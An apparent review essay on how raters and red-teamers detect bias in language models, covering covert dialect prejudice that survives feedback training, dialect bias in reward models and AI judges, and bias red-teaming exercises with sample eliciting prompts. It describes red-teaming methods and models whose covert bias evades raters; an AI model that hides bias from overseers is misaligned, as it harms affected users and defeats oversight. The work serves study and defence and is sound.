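It is less clear how judging text affects a rater's reaction. A sexist remark from a colleague is upsetting partly because of what it reveals about him, and a chatbot's remark may not seem to reveal anything similar. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Participants read a text message from a man called John, sometimes with a note that AI had helped write parts of it. The researchers predicted that the note would make John seem less warm if he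 was thanking or apologising, but not if he was bragging or blaming someone. If raters treat a chatbot's text as poor evidence of anyone's character, the outrage deficit could be larger for text than for hiring. But a rater's task is to judge the answer, not its author, so she may not consider the author's character at all.

Most experiments that vary the source label on text find that people judge AI more harshly, or that the label makes no difference. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, on rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters couldn't tell AI text from human text without labels. With labels, they favoured the text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

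*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports a smaller penalty. Its 500 participants rated the quality of written advice at 3.91 on average when it was labelled human-written and 3.60 when it was labelled AI-written (*d* = 0.26). They rated advice actually written by a language model higher on cognitive empathy, so the penalty came from the label and not from worse writing.

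*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labelling a very short story as written by an AI or a human had no reliable effect on how creative, original or enjoyable 254 people found it, although they assumed the human version had taken far longer to write. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with non-moral judgements, and with moral judgements about impersonal situations, when they believed an AI had written them. But participants were guessing the source, and some may have guessed "AI" because they disagreed with the judgement.

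These experiments measured quality, enjoyment or agreement, not whether people thought a text was biased. A rater could easily think that a chatbot writes badly and still excuse its sexism. The closest evidence on faults in content comes from Nahar and colleagues' research on logical fallacies, in which people were more critical of comments labelled as AI-written than of the same comments labelled as human-written. So we have little reason to assume that raters will show the outrage deficit, and some reason to expect the opposite.

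### Which kinds of leniency change a rating

Suppose that raters do go easier on an AI's bias. A simple example shows when this would matter. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the value of an answer to a rater is:

u = helpfulness − w × bias

The weight *w* is how much the rater minds bias compared with how much she values helpfulness. Answer A is helpful but biased (helpfulness 1.0, bias 1). Answer B is plainer and unbiased (helpfulness 0.6, bias 0).

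| Weight on bias (w) | Value of A | Value of B | Raters choose B | Trained model writes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 47.5% | 27% |

The last column assumes that the model originally wrote A and B equally often, that the reward model learned the raters' values exactly, and that β is 0.1. Real training is messier, but the column shows that a shift of a few percentage points in the ratings can greatly affect which answer the model gives. After training, the model favours the biased answer if *w* is below 0.4, the difference in helpfulness between the two answers.

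In the larger AeonTech experiment on outrage, average outrage was about a sixth lower for the algorithm than for the human. If *w*, the weight on bias, shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Raters would still prefer the unbiased answer, though by less. Only a reduction of more than a third would reverse their preference. But the starting weight is arbitrary, and if it were 0.45, a reduction of a sixth would be enough to reverse it.

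A weaker preference is harder to learn, even when raters still favor the right response overall. A developer would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for B at the 5% significance level if raters choose B 55% of the time, and about 3,140 if they choose it 52.5% of the time. A reward model can combine evidence from many different requests, but weaker preferences are still harder for it to learn, especially if only a small share of comparisons involve bias.

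Now suppose that raters add 0.2 to the value of anything an AI writes, biased or not. At a *w* of 0.6, A goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and B from 0.6 to 0.8. The difference is still 0.2, so raters still choose B 55% of the time. General goodwill towards AI cancels out because it benefits both answers equally. General dislike cancels out too, so the penalty Zhu and colleagues found for AI-labelled text might have no effect on ordinary comparisons, in which an AI wrote both answers. Leniency about *bias* doesn't cancel out, because only one of the answers is biased.

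Both kinds of leniency can change pass-or-fail safety ratings. If a rater fails any answer whose bias seems more serious than 0.45, answer A fails at a *w* of 0.6. It passes if *w* drops to 0.3, and it also passes if *w* stays at 0.6 but she subtracts 0.2 from the seriousness of anything a machine does. In signal detection terms, that subtraction has the same effect as a higher criterion. It doesn't cancel out here, because she isn't comparing answer A with a second answer that gets the same subtraction.

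Bias can do as much damage when raters miss it as when they notice it but mind it less. If half the raters notice the bias in A and give it a weight of 0.6, while the other half miss it and judge on helpfulness alone, B wins about 47.6% of comparisons. The result is almost the same if every rater notices the bias but minds it half as much. A developer who sees only the choices can't tell which has happened.

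Two equally biased answers are a more serious problem. If the model makes the surgeon a man in both stories, the bias term is the same on both sides and cancels out of the comparison, so the reward model learns nothing from the rater's objection, however strong it is.

A developer can rely less on how much weight raters give to bias by asking them about helpfulness and bias separately, then deciding for itself how much each answer counts. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that a single preference judgement can't capture several dimensions. Separate ratings would still be inaccurate if raters under-reported bias, but raters could no longer let a more detailed answer outweigh it.

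### Raters' own attitudes

The evidence that raters' attitudes affect their ratings is stronger than the evidence that the source label does. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which politically and demographically diverse participants rated how toxic social media posts were. Some posts contained anti-Black language, some were vulgar, and some were in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar.

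More conservative participants, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A developer who trained a model on their judgements could make it more tolerant of racism and less tolerant of people who write in African American English.

The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the participants could explain part of the association. But the association fits the premise that how much a rater condemns something affects how she rates it. It also suggests that developers should focus on whom they hire to judge outputs, since they can't do much about the fact that the outputs come from an AI.

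Outsiders can rarely check those choices. Mire and colleagues point out that little public information exists about who annotates most of the datasets behind reward models. One exception is *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations that records raters' demographic details. It keeps all of the many ratings each conversation received so that researchers can see how they vary by race, age and gender, and how much the method of combining them affects the verdict. If 70% of raters see no problem in an answer but most of the Black raters do, a simple majority vote would hide the disagreement.

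### Bias that feedback training leaves in place

The evidence suggests that human feedback considerably reduces openly racist outputs, while a less visible kind of bias remains. If raters were so lenient that models learned to be biased, we might expect feedback to leave the openly racist outputs alone.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) by giving language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning. For example, one tweet might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other "I am so happy". They then measured how likely each model was to complete a sentence about the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts didn't mention race. *Nature* published the research as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their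 dialect* (2024).

To see what human feedback had done, they compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 to 2. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, and the top adjectives changed from words such as "aggressive" and "loud" to words such as "brilliant" and "passionate". The average did not change significantly when only the dialect revealed the speaker's race (−1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5's top adjectives in that test were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious".

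The same prejudice affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time.

The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is weak because the models may have differed in more than human feedback. Each test also used only 18 measurements, so it could have missed a sizeable change in the covert stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues say that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism, but the results fit a more modest claim, that the training improved what raters could see and had no clear effect on the covert stereotypes.

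A rater who sees a chatbot call Black people aggressive can mark the answer down. The large improvement in open stereotypes suggests that raters' condemnation, together with the developer's rules, was strong enough to have an effect. But a chatbot with a hidden bias against a user's dialect may never write anything that a rater could object to, and in that case stronger condemnation of AI bias wouldn't help.

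Later tests partly confirm this. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differed only in their later training. In explicit questions, they asked each model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to revolvers and white to wallets. In implicit questions, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet". The later training reduced biased responses to the explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them on the implicit questions from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

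Sun and colleagues think the trained model doesn't represent "black" as a possible reference to race, so its safeguards don't activate. In a smaller Llama 3 model, pushing the internal representation of the words towards race reduced the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. But some of the 91.4% could reflect gloomy associations with the colour black rather than a view about Black people. Describing the words explicitly as colours produced 93.6%, almost the same as the original wording, while using names typical of Black and white Americans brought the figure down to 38.5%, which leans slightly the other way.

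Research on dialect avoids that ambiguity. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, 260 statements in four varieties of English. The models had to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They linked negative words more strongly with African American English than with standard American English, and all ten did so in the roommate version. They also described speakers of Nigerian Pidgin unfavourably, and in the neighbour version the word whose probability the dialect raised most was "foreign".

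The average effect for African American English was small (*d* = 0.18), only modestly larger than the shifts that appeared when the researchers replaced the dialect with a trivial detail, such as whether someone likes red or blue. But its direction was consistent, and a rater reading the models' ordinary answers could not see the effect. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites other research in which explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models got larger.

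### Bias inside reward models

Reward models show more directly what a system has learned from ratings. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. They ran the test first in what they call White Mainstream English, then in an automatic translation into African American English. The models picked the better answer about 78% of the time in the original and 74% in the translation. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

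When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out the PIN. When the request and answers were in African American English, it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Mistakes like that could make a chatbot less safe for some users, even if every rater had strongly disapproved of discrimination.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer than to its translation, with a *d* between 0.44 and 1.03. This is weaker evidence of prejudice because the translations may have sounded odd. People who checked one of the two translation methods rated its naturalness at about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used pairs that people had written, nine of the models scored African American English significantly higher and six scored mainstream English significantly higher. The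 researchers scored those texts without a prompt, which may also have affected the results.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found similarly unstable preferences. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to the same correct answer depending on the dialect of the question, but which dialect scored higher depended on the subject. On average, they favoured standard English for questions about algorithms and African American English for questions about logic and planning. The effects were small, with a *d* of 0.25 at most.

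Yang warns that a reward model's biases pass into the language model it trains. But the kind of bias in this test might not, for the same reason that general leniency cancels out. During training, an answer competes with other answers to the *same* question. If a reward model takes 0.2 off the score of every answer to a question in African American English, the ranking of those answers stays the same. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying because it means the ranking changed.

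Neither study attributes these faults to raters judging an AI leniently. Yang found signs of unequal treatment at every stage of development, including before any human feedback. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was also less accurate on reasoning questions in African American English. A rater comparing two answers to one of these questions can choose the better one, but she can't see that a speaker of standard English would have received an even better answer.

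### When the rater is an AI

A developer can also use another language model as the judge. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a list of written principles, and its choices help to train the reward model. Some preference data involves no judge. For example, part of the benchmark that Mire and colleagues used is based on the assumption that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's. Developers reveal so little about who or what supplied their ratings that outsiders can't say with confidence how far AI judges have replaced people.

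An AI judge can apply a rule without getting tired or first feeling outraged. A developer can tell it exactly how to weigh bias against helpfulness and check whether it does. But if the judge learned from human ratings, it may have learned to give bias the same weight the raters did. Copies of one judge are also likely to miss the same things, whereas human raters differ in what they overlook, so some of them may catch what others miss.

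AI judges also have the covert associations that human feedback leaves in place, and the format of the task can strengthen them. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated each tweet alone in one version and saw both together in another.

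The models generally rated the tweets in African American English worse even when the tweets were presented separately. For articulateness, the gap was *d* = 0.59 to 0.69. Presenting the tweets together usually widened the gap, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. The increase was less consistent in the other versions of Llama tested.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting what Hofmann and colleagues found, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, a subject developers have trained models to treat carefully. A label that names a dialect may not prompt the same care, and it could draw attention to the features the model associates with poor writing.

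Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by training a Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the gap for about half of the traits but increased it for others. Side-by-side ratings were just as mixed. A simpler precaution would be to have an AI judge score each answer separately and let the developer compare the scores. The judge's associations would still affect each score, as the separate ratings show, but there would be no standard English version alongside to sharpen the contrast.

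## Red teaming and tests that do not depend on a rater's reaction

Unlike most raters, red-teamers start work expecting the model to fail. Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers to attack its language models and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022).

In signal detection terms, an instruction like that should lower the red-teamer's criterion, because her job is to find bad outputs and a mistaken flag usually has little consequence for her. It should also make leniency towards machines matter less, since she can report a sexist answer without being angry about it. But it doesn't give her more evidence than a rater has. If a chatbot nearly always makes the surgeon a man, a red-teamer who asks for one story will see nothing unusual, however keen she is to find bias.

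Pay also affects what red-teamers look for. Anthropic paid for each set of five conversations whether or not the attacks worked, and some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for insulting terms for one target after another. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes that paid outsiders to report AI bias, with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter's programme awarded more points for a bias that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this scoring discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people.

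### What people find when they look for bias

In autumn 2023, 52 students and staff entered Penn State's Bias-a-Thon contest, submitting 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from AI systems, mostly ChatGPT. In the winning entry, models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable than people with low ones, according to Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*.

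Some contestants wrote requests that revealed patterns. One asked ChatGPT for ten love stories at once and saw how rarely gay couples appeared. Another asked for pictures of academics at a conference and got some women, then asked for academics winning awards and got only men. Raters can't test for patterns this way because they don't write the requests.

A contestant's screenshot only records what a model did once, so Guo, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?*, retested 66 of the prompts on nine models, 20 times each. They counted 53 prompts, or 80%, as reproducible, but their standard was lenient. A prompt that forced a choice between two options passed if any of the nine models chose the same option at least 15 times out of 20. A model choosing at random would do that about 4% of the time, so if all nine chose at random, a prompt would have about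 a 32% chance of passing. A prompt that asked for text passed if any model gave even one biased answer.

The retest is better evidence that these prompts can produce bias than that they usually do. On the prompts that asked for text, 17% to 29% of answers were biased, depending on the model. The retest included no technical attacks for comparison, so it can't support the university's headline that lay intuition works as well as technical attacks.

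Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran a larger exercise in late 2024. It brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. Another 308 people took part online. Participants wrote prompts like those an ordinary user might write, and they earned the most points for drawing out bias with a single prompt. Annotators then decided which flagged answers were biased.

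The in-person group flagged 2,209 answers and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or about 60%, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The annotators accepted 67% of the flags in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA thinks this suggests that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills may have contributed.

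Differences between the annotators could also explain the gap, because the agency's staff and affiliates judged the English answers, while annotators from each country judged the answers in that country's language. The percentages leave out every answer that nobody flagged, so they don't measure how often the models were biased. The agency's next challenge tested for data leakage rather than stereotypes (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

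In the 2024 exercise, one participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean men who were in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, and the participant flagged this as a racial stereotype. But assigning one name from each group at random would produce the same arrangement one time in six. Someone who knows the stereotypes can spot the match at once, but would have to repeat the prompt to learn whether the model produces it more often than chance would. Five matches in a row would be hard to dismiss, because chance would produce them in only about one in 7,800 sets of five dialogues.

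### Assigning targets at random

Red-teamers who choose their own targets tend to return to familiar ones. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that assigns targets instead. A program generated each red-teamer's instructions from randomly combined settings, including which rule to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. The 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, and the company paid them for their time so they had no reason to rush.

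Because the targets were random, the researchers could compare how often the model failed for each group. They found no significant difference by race or gender alone, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. Nobody could have learned this from a single conversation, and a red-teamer who tested race and gender separately would also have missed it.

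### Disagreement about whether an attack worked

Somebody still has to judge whether each attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attacks on Anthropic's models, on a five-point scale of how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa was only 0.32 for the reviewers and the attacker together. Reducing the ratings to a yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

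Later figures vary. Weidinger and colleagues report 0.50 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, or 0.47 when they reduced the ratings to a yes or no. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.80 for ratings of harm, but only 0.53 for answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5. That model refused most often, and when almost every answer gets the same rating, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), which repeats the exercise on newer models, describes the prompts as covering illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour rather than bias. The overall alpha may be higher because people agree more easily about those harms.

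Some of the disagreement in the Google DeepMind exercise was about blame. When a red-teamer had pushed the model into a harmful answer, some annotators argued that the red-teamer was at fault for forcing or tricking it. This is a kind of leniency towards the machine from people doing real rating work. It is also a poor reason to pass an answer, since the exercise was meant to find out what the model could be made to say.

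Using software to judge responses doesn't settle these disputes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses. The evaluators' agreement with one human annotator ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. One evaluator rated Llama 3 as significantly easier to attack than Llama 2, another's ratings leaned the opposite way, and the human labels showed little difference. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

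### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester gives a system many pairs of inputs that differ only in a group trait, then counts how often the results differ and in which direction. This doesn't require anyone to judge how bad an output looks.

Suppose a developer sends a model 200 pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, with each application in a separate conversation. In 158 pairs the model recommends both applicants or neither. In 30 it recommends only the man, and in 12 only the woman. If sex made no difference, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and we would expect about 21 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from an even split:

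(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

A model that ignored sex would produce a value at least this high about 0.55% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.0055). Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly gives about 0.8%, which is still strong evidence that the model favours men.

However, a rater who saw only one pair would have little to object to. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so any one of the 30 pairs that favoured the man could be a fluke, and 12 pairs went the other way.

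Pairing also reduces the number of applications needed. Suppose the model recommended both applicants in 100 of the 158 pairs with matching results. It would then have recommended 130 of the 200 men (65%) and 112 of the 200 women (56%). If these had been 400 unrelated applicants, the same gap would not have been statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.07), because differences in their qualifications would have added random variation. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the developer needs about 200 pairs, compared with about 460 men and 460 women without pairing.

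The arithmetic assumes that the pairs are independent. If the developer wrote only ten résumés and made 20 slightly different pairs from each, most of the 30 results in favour of men could come from two or three résumés. Putting both applicants in one prompt causes another problem, because a model may favour whichever comes first. IMDA noticed signs of this when participants forced models to choose between two groups, and it suggests reversing the order of the names to check whether the order determined the answer.

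A paired test mainly helps people notice bias. It also helps them call the difference discrimination, because it rules out the excuse that the men were better qualified. People can still object that a machine has no motive, and someone has to decide whether a nine-point gap is a reason to delay a release.

### What a paired test misses

A paired test can only vary traits the tester has thought of, and few people would have thought to test for cheekbones before the Bias-a-Thon. Red-teamers can suggest traits, and a paired test can then check whether the bias is real. Testing every trait anyone can think of isn't a good substitute, because 100 tests at the 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms even if the model had no biases.

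A program can also pass a paired test and still produce unequal outcomes. If a tester had changed only the name on a résumé sent to Amazon's recruiting tool, both versions would have benefited equally from the verbs the tool favoured. To find this kind of bias, she would need to compare the results for real applicants.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. A model that favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs might choose men and women equally often across 200 pairs, so the tester should look at each kind of job separately, which takes more pairs.

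Open-ended text is even harder to test because it may not pick a winner that a tester can count. In the Singapore exercise, one participant asked a model how to persuade two co-founders, a man and a woman, that their South Asian engineers should wear Japanese business dress. The pitch to the man stressed the company's image and competitiveness, while the one to the woman stressed morale and inclusion. Neither pitch is clearly worse. A tester could count how often the model mentions competitiveness to each sex, but only after noticing that it might matter, and would then have to check the idea on new pitches.

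Other language models could score the text, but they may also disagree with each other. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models given identical instructions judged the treatment advice in a set of answers, and their agreement was barely better than chance (average kappa 0.118).

### Helping overseers notice bias

Some patterns of bias will still be caught only if people notice them, and showing overseers group totals would help. A recruiter's screen could show each group's pass rate among all the applicants the company had screened that year, not only the few she had reviewed herself. The evidence is indirect. In the experiments on Uber drivers and Airbnb listings, participants recognised bias after seeing a summary of many ratings, but the researchers had also told them what to look for, and there was no comparison group that did the task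 without a summary.

An employer could also mix outputs it knows to be biased, along with matching unbiased ones, into an overseer's ordinary queue. From the share of each kind she flags, it could calculate her sensitivity (how well she tells the two apart) and her criterion (how readily she flags any output). Jakob and colleagues measured both in much the same way in their pay-raise experiment.

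A few seeded cases aren't enough to judge one overseer. If she flags 12 of 20 biased outputs, her hit rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 outputs, the margin falls to about 10 points. Seeding also measures only the kinds of bias the employer included, so an overseer could score well on blatant sexism and still miss prejudice against speakers of a dialect.

Automatic warnings are another option. *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that comments on people's requests to an image generator. If someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the tool warned that the request could reinforce the idea that women's beauty is mainly physical, and suggested "enchanting individuals" instead. The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to this coaching, to coaching on writing more detailed prompts, or to no coaching.

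Participants who received the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than those who received none, and more confidence in their prompts than either of the other groups. But both kinds of coaching made the system more frustrating to use, according to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026). Some people resented feeling reprimanded, and the tool issued a bias warning about a request for "a cute toad".

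The coaching made people more aware that AI can be biased, but it may not have made them better at recognising biased images. It might only have made them quicker to call any image biased, and warnings about unbiased images could teach them to ignore the tool. The coaching also indirectly increased trust in the system, which could be a drawback if users are supposed to be checking it.

### Helping overseers judge what they notice

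Specific questions could help overseers who notice a difference but disagree about whether to call it discrimination, because a rater can say whether an answer insults women without deciding what counts as discrimination. But specific questions aren't always more reliable. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), agreement among raters on whether a comment was hate speech had an alpha of 0.66. Agreement was higher on five of the nine more specific questions, including respect (0.81) and insults (0.72), but lower on the other four, including dehumanisation (0.55). Developers should therefore test their questions before relying on them.

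A specific standard can also carry a stereotype. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (2026), Mack, Jiang and colleagues found that participants wanted disabled people in the images to "look" disabled, which sometimes perpetuated stereotypes.

More direct evidence supports recruiting raters from the affected groups. In the Google DeepMind exercise, members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. The researchers report both 30% and 39% for everyone else, but the combined figure is probably about 40%, since they also report 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes. The difference was significant for hate speech, where the targeted group's figure was 50%, but not for stereotypes, where it was 44%.

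A higher rate doesn't prove better detection, because there was no independent record of which conversations broke the rules. But members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other annotators more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudice. The two groups seem to have noticed different things, which a lower threshold for objecting wouldn't explain on its own. This fits the finding that Black participants were more likely to identify racially skewed training data. Members of the targeted group were not significantly better or worse at attacking the model, so a developer with few such people might do better to have them judge the results.

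Hiding the source is meant to remove any leniency towards bias that comes from knowing a machine wrote the text, but it may not achieve much. Most of the outrage experiments compared an algorithm with a person, so they don't show how people would react to a decision with no label. In the research on logical fallacies, it was the human label that made people more forgiving. If the same is true of biased text, a developer who let raters assume that a person wrote the answers could make them *less* critical. Ford and colleagues hid which model had written each answer, which is easier to do and stops raters from favouring a particular company, but doesn't hide that an AI wrote it.

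A developer can build the last step, acting, into the task. Anthropic's red-teamers saw two possible replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one, and the company used those choices to train its models. The red-teamers did not have to file a complaint or override anything. Larger models became harder to attack according to the score they had been trained to improve, but the red-teamers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. This is a reason to measure the results of such training with a test that was not used in the training.
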